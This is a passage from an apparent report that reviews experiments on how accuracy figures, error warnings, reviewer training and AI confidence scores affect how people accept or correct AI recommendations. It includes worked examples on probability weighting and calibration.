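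The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. Participants averaged 52%. About half of their mistakes came from accepting wrong recommendations and half from rejecting right ones. They therefore accepted about two-thirds of the seven right recommendations and four-fifths of the three wrong ones. The loans that misled the system probably misled the participants too. A reviewer who becomes a little more trusting or sceptical in that situation still doesn't know which recommendations to reject.

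The analogies did seem to help some people understand the system. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy said they understood the system better. On a five-point scale for usefulness, they rated the weather comparison 3.7 and the train comparison 2.4. But 57 of the 102 people in the analogy group gave negative comments, and 14 of those 57 said the percentage was clear enough by itself.

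In a second study, He and colleagues gave each of 248 people all three analogies, with four loans for each. Participants were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, yet they relied on the system about as much with either analogy. A badly chosen analogy is therefore unlikely to explain the first result. But the second study had no group without analogies, so it can't show whether analogies are better than a bare figure.

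These findings fit with the speed-dating results better than they first appear to. In the first half of that experiment, stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made little difference, and 75% is close to that range. He and colleagues avoided figures of 90% or more because they wanted a system that people had reason to question. They also chose a sample large enough to detect an effect about as big as the largest in the speed-dating experiments, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Their results are therefore good evidence that a figure of 75% has no large effect on people's decisions, but weak evidence that it has no effect.

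People may still reject much of an AI's good advice after learning how accurate it is, as a more recent experiment shows. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. Explanations raised their confidence but not their score, which was 48.8%. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the accuracy figure because every participant received it, and the reported statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants. He and colleagues suspect that people who reject good advice overestimate their own skill.

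### Probability weighting and wording

Another possible reason is that people do not take probabilities at face value. When they choose between gambles, they tend to overreact to small probabilities and underreact to large ones. Psychologists and economists describe this with a probability weighting function, which converts a stated probability, *p*, into the weight that it carries in a decision, *w*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a widely used version in 1992. With their estimate for a typical person choosing between possible gains, it is:

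*w* = *p*⁰·⁶¹ ÷ [*p*⁰·⁶¹ + (1 − *p*)⁰·⁶¹]¹·⁶⁴

If both exponents were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With these exponents, the curve lies above the true probability up to about one third and below it after that. The curve is fairly flat in the middle and steep near 100%, which may partly explain why 60% and 70% had so little effect on the speed-dating participants while 90% and 95% had more, although the experiment did not test this theory.

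*Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to software that makes suggestions or corrects what a user enters. The theory predicts that people will use inaccurate help too much and accurate help too little. The researchers reanalysed data from an earlier study and found biases that matched this prediction.

The theory also implies that wording can matter. "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" describe the same system, but the weights people give the two numbers may not add up to 100%. The table applies the formula to each wording. In the last column, the formula gives the weight of the error rate, and subtracting that weight from 100% gives the weight left for a correct answer.

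| True accuracy | Weight on a correct answer after hearing the share correct | Weight on a correct answer after hearing the share incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 60% | 47% | 63% |
| 80% | 61% | 74% |
| 90% | 71% | 81% |
| 95% | 79% | 87% |

On these numbers, a reviewer who hears "20% incorrect" should be more willing to accept an output than one who hears "80% correct". The table only applies a formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gambles, though, and in practice the effect could easily go the other way, because the word "incorrect" draws attention to failure. An organisation can avoid depending on either wording by giving both numbers, for example "right on 160 of 200 test cases and wrong on 40".

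Probability weighting can explain some misjudgments, but on its own it can't make someone prefer the less accurate of two sources, because a higher probability always gets a higher weight. If a referee knows that the tool is right 90% of the time and that they are right 80% of the time, the formula reduces those numbers to 71% and 61%, but the tool still has the higher number.

The distortion matters more when the alternative is certain. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and a referee can spend half an hour on a check that is sure to reveal any error. The check removes a 10% risk, but a referee who treats 90% as 71% will value it as if it removed a 29% risk, and will spend too much time checking an accurate tool. With a tool that is right less than a third of the time, the same bias leads to too little checking. That is rarely a concern with yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss would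 do better, but it could be when a tool has to pick from dozens of diagnoses.

### Accepting more without catching more

An overall accuracy figure applies equally to every output, so even a reviewer who interprets it perfectly can't use it to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. In the terms of the combat experiments, the figure can change the reviewer's response bias but not their sensitivity.

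Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. A reviewer who has not been told its accuracy accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Being told an impressive figure raises both rates by ten percentage points, and being told a disappointing one lowers both by ten.

| | Disappointing figure | No figure | Impressive figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 800) | 560 | 640 | 720 |
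| Wrong answers corrected (of 200) | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Final accuracy | 66% | 72% | 78% |

Telling reviewers the impressive figure improves final accuracy only because they leave more right answers alone; they catch fewer errors than before. If they accepted every answer, accuracy would rise further, to 80%, but their review would have no effect. Reviewers told the disappointing figure correct more errors, and might look more diligent to a supervisor, but they change so many right answers to wrong ones that final accuracy falls.

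To be more accurate than the tool alone, the reviewer needs a larger gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones reaches 84% accuracy, although they correct no more errors than the reviewer who heard no figure. A low accuracy figure might produce some of this improvement by making people read more carefully, but neither He and colleagues' loan study nor the speed-dating experiments provide evidence that it does.

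An overall accuracy figure is most useful to someone who already has evidence about the case, such as a target's appearance in the combat experiments or a repealed statute in a draft ruling. But hearing that the tool is 90% accurate gives the referee no particular reason to look up the statute.

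## Telling reviewers which errors to expect and where

A reviewer who is told that a drafting tool sometimes cites the wrong state law has a reason to look up the statute. To give such a warning, evaluators must find a pattern in the system's errors. The warning helps only if reviewers can recognise the pattern in the case before them and work out the right answer, or at least know whom to ask.

### How evaluators find patterns of failure

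The easiest method is to sort test cases by labels they already have, such as the type of appeal, and count the errors in each group. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group is worth telling people about:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

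In the invented test of 200 appeals, resignations account for 18 of the tool's 20 errors, so their coverage is 90%. But the tool also got 82 resignations right, so their error ratio (errors divided by correct answers) is only 0.22. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, which requires the AI to be wrong at least one time in three. That cut-off would exclude resignations despite their high coverage. The researchers accept that high-stakes work or a very accurate model may call for a lower cut-off, and a benefits office would clearly need one.

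Errors are sometimes less concentrated. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each required. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had five skills above the cut-off, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Users of GPT-4o have fewer skills to remember, but almost nine-tenths of its errors involve other skills.

When no useful labels exist, evaluators can train a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues did this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with a model that predicts whether people in California earn more than $80,000 a year. They replaced each person's income in the data with a note of whether the model had predicted it correctly. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate the right predictions from the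 wrong ones. People who end up at the same point in the tree form a group, and the model's local accuracy is the share of that group it predicted correctly.

This method needs a lot of data. The researchers built the full tree with data from about 138,000 people. Its 517 nodes imply 259 final groups, or some 530 people per group. An agency with 200 test appeals would have less than one appeal per group on average. Even with all that data, the tree distinguished right predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common outcomes.

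A third method groups cases by similarity. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, convert each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. An algorithm looks for neighbourhoods of cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do. A language model then describes each neighbourhood in words. The algorithm finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description. In one example, the language model first described a set of road images as showing a highway at night, then added in revision that the highway was uncongested.

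A fluent description can still miss the pattern. When Stringham and colleagues tried this method on models whose weak groups they already knew, it did not identify those groups accurately. They came closer by giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what the questions had in common.

### Accuracy on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues then tested whether local accuracy helps people make decisions. They asked 272 US adults to each judge whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000, using details such as age, education and working hours. A control group worked without AI. Four other groups saw the model's predictions, and three of those were also given information about its accuracy. The model was right on 32 of the 40 individuals, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

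| Information given | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The groups that saw confidence or local accuracy did significantly better than the control group, but the researchers compared their scores only with that group's, and they recruited the control group in a separate batch. People who saw local accuracy scored 2.5 percentage points higher than people who saw only predictions. That is one extra correct answer in 40, which could easily be chance given the reported standard errors. A joint test of all five groups fell just short of statistical significance.

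How people used the predictions is stronger evidence. Behzad and colleagues estimated the odds that a person would follow the model, relative to the odds for people who saw only its predictions. They chose the cases so that four of the model's eight errors came with local accuracy and confidence levels both below 80%, which was a useful warning. The other four came with figures above 80%, which were falsely reassuring. In the table, a value of 2 means the odds of following the model doubled, and 0.5 means they halved.

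| Information added to the prediction | Model right | Model wrong, figure below 80% | Model wrong, figure above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing people the model's overall accuracy increased their acceptance of its predictions by about the same amount whether the predictions were right or wrong, although the increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance. Showing them local accuracy made them more likely to accept right predictions and less likely to accept the wrong ones that came with a warning.

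But the same information nearly doubled the odds that people followed the model when it was wrong about someone from a group it usually got right. The figures were accurate, but a model that is right on 90% of a group is still wrong on one prediction in ten, and a reviewer who knows the 90% has less reason to look for that error. How much a reviewer gains overall depends on what share of the errors fall in groups where the model is weak. The researchers fixed that share at half, but it could be higher or lower in real work.

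Behzad and colleagues conclude that local accuracy helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did. The differences between those two groups were not statistically significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so over ten practice cases and 40 scored ones they could find out for themselves how far to trust the figures. Few reviewers get that feedback, and a referee may never learn that a signed ruling was wrong.

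### Written warnings

Reviewers may find a sentence about a weakness easier to use than a percentage beside every case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 online workers. Each worker spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, either alone, with an AI, or with an AI and written warnings about its weak spots. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only three of ten cases from two types it was weak on. For the hotel reviews, these were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When one of these came up, the warning gave the AI's accuracy on that type, 40% or 20%.

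On hotel reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the warnings scored significantly higher than people working alone. But adding the warnings to the AI did not significantly raise overall scores on any task. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help, neither the AI nor the warnings made a detectable difference.

The warnings about hotel reviews had no detectable effect on the reviews they concerned. People who used the AI with warnings did better than people working alone, but only on the ordinary reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people followed the AI on those reviews because they saw no warning. They also suspect that people who did see a warning didn't know whether to override the AI's answer.

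Participants could still have used the warnings to beat the AI. Each review was either real or fake, so reversing answers that were right 20% of the time would make them right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed every answer that carried a warning and accepted the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fakes. Participants averaged less than the AI's own 73%. In practice, developers who found such a group could reverse the answers themselves. Reviewers are more likely to face a group like the resignation appeals, where the tool is weaker than usual but still right 82% of the time. There, a warning is a reason to look harder, and reversing the answers would make most of them wrong.

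The warnings worked better for two species of woodpecker the AI often confused. People working alone could usually tell the species apart, but people who saw the AI's answers without a warning did significantly worse. With the warning, accuracy recovered. For tasks like this one, the warning named the two categories the AI confused, so people knew which other answer to consider, and they could also see the bird for themselves.

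### Training on examples

Another approach is to let reviewers practise on cases that illustrate the AI's strengths and weaknesses. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), online workers answered selected questions about written passages, found out whether they and the AI were right, and wrote a lesson from each example. About half of them identified where the AI tended to fail, and those people did better afterwards. The lesson may not have caused the improvement, since people who are good at spotting patterns may also be good at the questions.

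For their 2023 experiments, Mozannar and colleagues therefore wrote the lessons in advance, using the descriptions from their algorithm. In the main experiment, people judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Trainees tried an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the wider group of images it belonged to, with accuracy figures for people and for the AI and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. They repeated the examples they had got wrong. About 50 people in each condition then judged 20 new images.

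| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% |
| People with AI, practice and feedback but no descriptions | 80.4% |
| People with AI, full training | 82.6% |
| People with AI, full training and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% |

Full training raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over the untrained group, and trained people also decided faster. The group that practised without descriptions did not improve significantly. However, the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, and they practised on examples from different algorithms, so these results do not show that the descriptions made the difference.

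Everyone in the experiment, including the untrained group, had first read a card giving the AI's average accuracy, the average person's accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. According to the card, the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of images with one to four, and 86% of images with none. But anyone who knew which of these three groups an image belonged to would already know whether it contained a traffic light, so the group figures couldn't help them judge the AI's answer. Telling reviewers about a weak group is useful only if they can recognise it before they know the right answer. For example, a reviewer can watch for appeals about resignations, but can't pick out "appeals that the tool wrongly denied" without first knowing which denials were wrong.

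The same training made no difference in a second experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without training and 74.4% with it. Another group that saw only on-screen recommendations about when to use the AI scored 69.8%. Mozannar and colleagues point to the wide gap in ability between people working alone, who scored 52.8%, and the AI, which scored 72.9%. The AI also sometimes wrote in its one-sentence explanations that it was unsure, which may already have given people a good warning of possible errors.

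Another explanation, from Stringham and colleagues, is that final accuracy is the wrong measure. Someone may correctly predict that the AI will fail on a maths question and still be unable to solve it themselves. The researchers found that teaching did improve people's predictions of whether the AI would succeed or fail. This helps a reviewer who can act on the prediction, such as by passing the case to a specialist, much more than one who has to settle every case alone.

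Some errors are harder to catch than others, even when reviewers know what kind to expect. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 people pairs of faces that commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught some of the false matches, but their success depended on which of four comparable systems had made the error. They also did worse when the system's security setting was stricter, probably because only very similar faces match at a strict setting. An agency that tightens the setting to get fewer false matches should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of those that remain. To measure that share, the agency would have to test its reviewers on those false matches, not just count them.

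### Leaving reviewers to find the errors

An organisation could skip the descriptions and let reviewers discover the AI's faults through use. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tried a structured version of this with 234 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI highlighted the ten words that most influenced each of its answers. After judging ten reviews, most participants "debugged" the AI on eight more: they corrected misleading highlights, decided whether the AI was right, and received feedback. They then judged another ten reviews. A control group did the same tasks without debugging or feedback.

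The exercise didn't help. Among the people who debugged, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before the exercise and only 30% of the time afterwards. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses made people less willing to rely on it. That is plausible, because the AI was wrong on half the debugging examples but only a fifth of the reviews before and after. Reviewers who study a collection of errors also need to know how rare those errors are.

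But the evidence for that explanation is weak. Participants in all groups thought the AI had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when the true number was eight, and their estimate for the last ten was almost the same. So they underrated the AI before they had debugged anything. The change between the two sets of reviews also did not differ significantly between people who debugged and people who did not. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline.

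Reviewers who notice a pattern by themselves can also overreact to it. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI tools in turn. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, so the second tool diagnosed dengue too often. They did not tell participants about this. Each tool was right on 30 of the 60 cases participants saw, so the tools had the same observed accuracy but different patterns of error.

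| When the person and the AI disagreed | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 55% | 12% |
| Person right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 58% | 75% |

People using the tool that overdiagnosed dengue resisted more of the bad advice but also rejected nearly all of the good advice. Warning them about the overdiagnosis might have helped them reject the dengue diagnoses and accept the others, but the experiment did not test this.

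Participants made the problem worse by neglecting base rates, even though they had read that colds are very common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Advice from the balanced tool lowered their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-heavy tool raised them by more than half. As the session went on, people using the dengue-heavy tool began to make the error they were supposed to catch, becoming more likely to choose dengue even before they saw the tool's advice.

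The very low rate of switching may exaggerate how badly people judged the tool. The researchers gave participants realistic base rates, but the cases did not follow them, and dengue was far more common in the experiment than in Europe. A participant who believed dengue was as rare as stated had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, even when it was right.

### Error rates and blame

The simplest way to group cases is by whether the AI flagged or cleared them. The error rates in these two groups are the false discovery rate and the false omission rate, respectively. Reviewers can always tell which group a case belongs to, so these rates should be among the most useful facts to give them. Yet no published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see these rates before reviewing an AI's output.

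A 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University ran that comparison on 1,334 members of the public acting as jurors. They read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the versions differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

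| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, jurors judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI significantly more harshly than one who had worked without AI. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false removed that difference. The effects in the cancer case were similar but weaker. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it doesn't.

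These results are about how other people judge a review afterward. The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version, so the study can't show whether knowing the error rate would have helped the radiologist find it.

The 50% false discovery rate that led jurors to excuse the radiologist was a good reason to look again. At that rate, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a real bleed. Suppose the radiologist then sees no bleed, which is ten times as likely on a healthy scan as on one with a bleed. The chance of a bleed is still about 9%. If a missed bleed does 20 times the harm of a needless follow-up, a follow-up is justified whenever that chance is above 4.8%.

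Fear of blame could still affect how reviewers behave. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 users of a tool that detects brain bleeds, 32.3% worried about their legal position when they overrode it. This worry may lead radiologists to defer to a flag they have good reason to reject. In the same survey, 30.8% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions.

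The order of the review also affects blame. In a follow-up by the same team, mock jurors again read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC (2026) reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, but only 52.9% did when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

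## Showing the AI's confidence in each answer

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score, such as 92%, to each answer, and a reviewer can use the scores to decide which answers to check. This works only if answers with high scores are right more often than answers with low ones. Developers can't know that until they check the scores against actual results.

### Where confidence scores come from

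A classifier is a system that assigns each case to one of several categories. It gives every category a raw number, called a logit, and picks the category with the highest. A formula called softmax then converts the logits, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, into positive numbers that add up to 100%:

score for category *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

Suppose a classifier gives three diseases logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula converts these to scores of 67%, 24% and 9%. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the diagnosis would be the same, but its score would be 87%. The formula doesn't take into account how often such diagnoses are right. Developers can measure that on test cases, then divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to bring the scores closer to the measured accuracy.

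*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes three sources of confidence for language models. The first is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them. This can be badly wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed pieces in a puzzle with an average confidence of 97.3%, but only 53.4% of the placements were right.

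The second method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. The third is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which researchers call verbal confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method works even when the vendor hides the model's internal probabilities.

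A reviewer needs to know which method produced a confidence score, because the methods can disagree widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on a hard test with ten options per question, the models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their word probabilities and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy.

### Testing the scores

To test calibration, evaluators group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a model's forecasts of success rather than its confidence in finished answers. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list unsolved problems in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it gave itself at least a 50% chance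 of solving. The model wrote down a probability for each problem and then attempted them all. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or had no clear answer, which left 87.

| Confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Solved | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
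| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of cases:

(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) ÷ 87 = 51.3 percentage points

A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero. This one's forecasts implied about 54 solutions, and it found nine.

The scores were still useful for ranking the problems. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. A mathematician could sensibly have started with the highest-scoring problems while ignoring the percentages.

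A drafting tool can also have zero calibration error but give scores that don't help a referee choose which drafts to check. This happens if the tool is right 90% of the time and marks every draft 90%. In the invented test of 200 appeals, a tool that marked every dismissal 98% and every resignation 82% would also have zero calibration error, but the referee could use its scores to decide to check the resignations first. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first tool's Brier score is 0.090 and the second's is 0.084.

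The referee needs only good ranking to decide which draft to check first, but needs calibration to decide when to stop. If a missed error again does 20 times the harm of a needless check, a draft is worth checking when its chance of error is above 4.8%. The referee can skip a draft marked 97% only if drafts with that mark are right at least 95.2% of the time.

Estimates of calibration error are uncertain. The top band in the table contains only one problem, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the result depends on how evaluators draw the bands. An agency with 200 test appeals and 20 errors would have only a few errors in each band.

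### How closely language models' confidence matches their accuracy

On average, language models' stated confidence is too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

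To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also had to give the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. The true probability came from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. A reviewer is therefore most likely to see inflated confidence scores on hard cases, where a warning would be most useful.

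Some models' confidence matched their success rate much more closely than others'. Across the whole life-expectancy task, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5% and a success rate of 54.2%. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a success rate of 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found similar variety among 15 somewhat newer models, which answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, which is the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence. The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those two models are the two best, and their scores are the same to three decimal places.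 The five poor results are stronger evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration, since several of those models were reasonably accurate.

Some models contain better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence the models wrote down. Adjusting the models so that their written confidence followed the internal signal substantially reduced the calibration error. A benefits office that rents a commercial model usually has no access to its internals, so it could not make this adjustment itself.

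A simpler sign of confidence is whether a model answers a question or declines to. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", meaning wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. If a model answers 60% of all questions correctly and never gives partial answers, a hallucination rate of 4% means that about 97% of the answers it gives are right, while a rate of 50% means that only 75% are.

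Calibration figures are sometimes public. Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, lists each model's calibration error, although it ranks the models by accuracy. Such a figure is weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be when it drafts benefit rulings, because calibration varies so much with the difficulty of the task.

### How people respond to confidence scores

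Experiments done before language models became common at work found that people may believe a confidence score without acting on it. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 online workers the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used before. Some participants saw confidence scores between 50% and 80% on all 40 predictions, and others saw scores between 80% and 100%. Participants also read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. After 20 predictions, they learned that it had been right on either 55% or 95% of them.

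The table gives the effects over the last 20 predictions. Each number is the difference between the high and low groups, in standard deviations.

| What varied | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | None detected |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. That would have been sensible in their experiment, because many of the confidence scores were misleading. Some participants saw confidence above 80% from a model that had been right 55% of the time, and others saw confidence below 80% from one that had been right 95% of the time. The experiment also can't show whether people follow an AI's high-confidence answers more than its low-confidence ones, because it compared people who saw only high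 scores with people who saw only low ones. Behzad and colleagues' income-prediction experiment is better evidence of this, and people in it did respond to the score on each prediction.

Confidence scores may improve decisions with some AIs but not others. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people identify objects in distorted images with help from one of three classifiers. About half saw only the classifier's top answer, and the rest saw its confidence in each of the 16 possible answers as a shade of green.

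| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |
| About as good | None detected | 41% higher |
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |

If people would otherwise be right on 70% of the images, these effects would raise that to about 73% with the best classifier and lower it to about 64% with the worst. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration explains the difference, because the worst classifier also had the largest calibration error, but they couldn't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. People who saw the shading also saw the classifier's second and third choices, so showing confidence may not have caused the whole effect.

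Some people misunderstand what the score means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one person took high confidence from a chatbot to mean that it had already checked its answer. A reviewer who believes this has little reason to check the answer again. Several people switched between conflicting interpretations in a single interview. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high", but a percentage doesn't prevent these misunderstandings. An organisation could instead show the test record behind the score, for example "of 50 test drafts with scores like this, 41 were right".

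People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they quickly find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 50 answers from a simulated AI was right. They could rely only on the AI's confidence, and they got feedback after every judgment. With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten. When the researchers reversed the confidence scores, so that low confidence went with right answers, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. These scores were unusually informative, since using them perfectly would have produced correct judgments 97% of the time. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they have little chance to make the same correction.

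Software could adjust the confidence it displays to allow for the way people weight probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* found that adjusting a calibrated model's probabilities in this way led people to make better decisions. By the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices about gambles, a screen would have to show about 99% for a reader to give an answer the weight that 90% deserves. A reviewer who compared the displayed figures with the test results would conclude that the AI was overconfident, and might stop trusting it.

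### Probabilities and explanations

Many tools show an explanation of the answer instead of a confidence score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares these approaches in two experiments with university students, one using visual puzzles and the other using logic questions from a law-school admission test. Each student answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six. Each group had 20 students.

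| Task and what students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 30 out of 80 wrong answers, while students who saw explanations corrected 13. The differences in correction rates across all the types of help fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055), and final accuracy did not differ significantly either. On the logic questions, explanations were clearly better. Students who saw them were the only group in that experiment to outperform the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

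Neither set of probabilities had been calibrated. For the puzzles, they were softmax scores from a specialised classifier, and were often spread over several options. For the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 generated its probabilities as text when prompted, and often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The logic experiment therefore shows that untested verbal confidence can be of little use, but it doesn't show how students would have done with calibrated scores.

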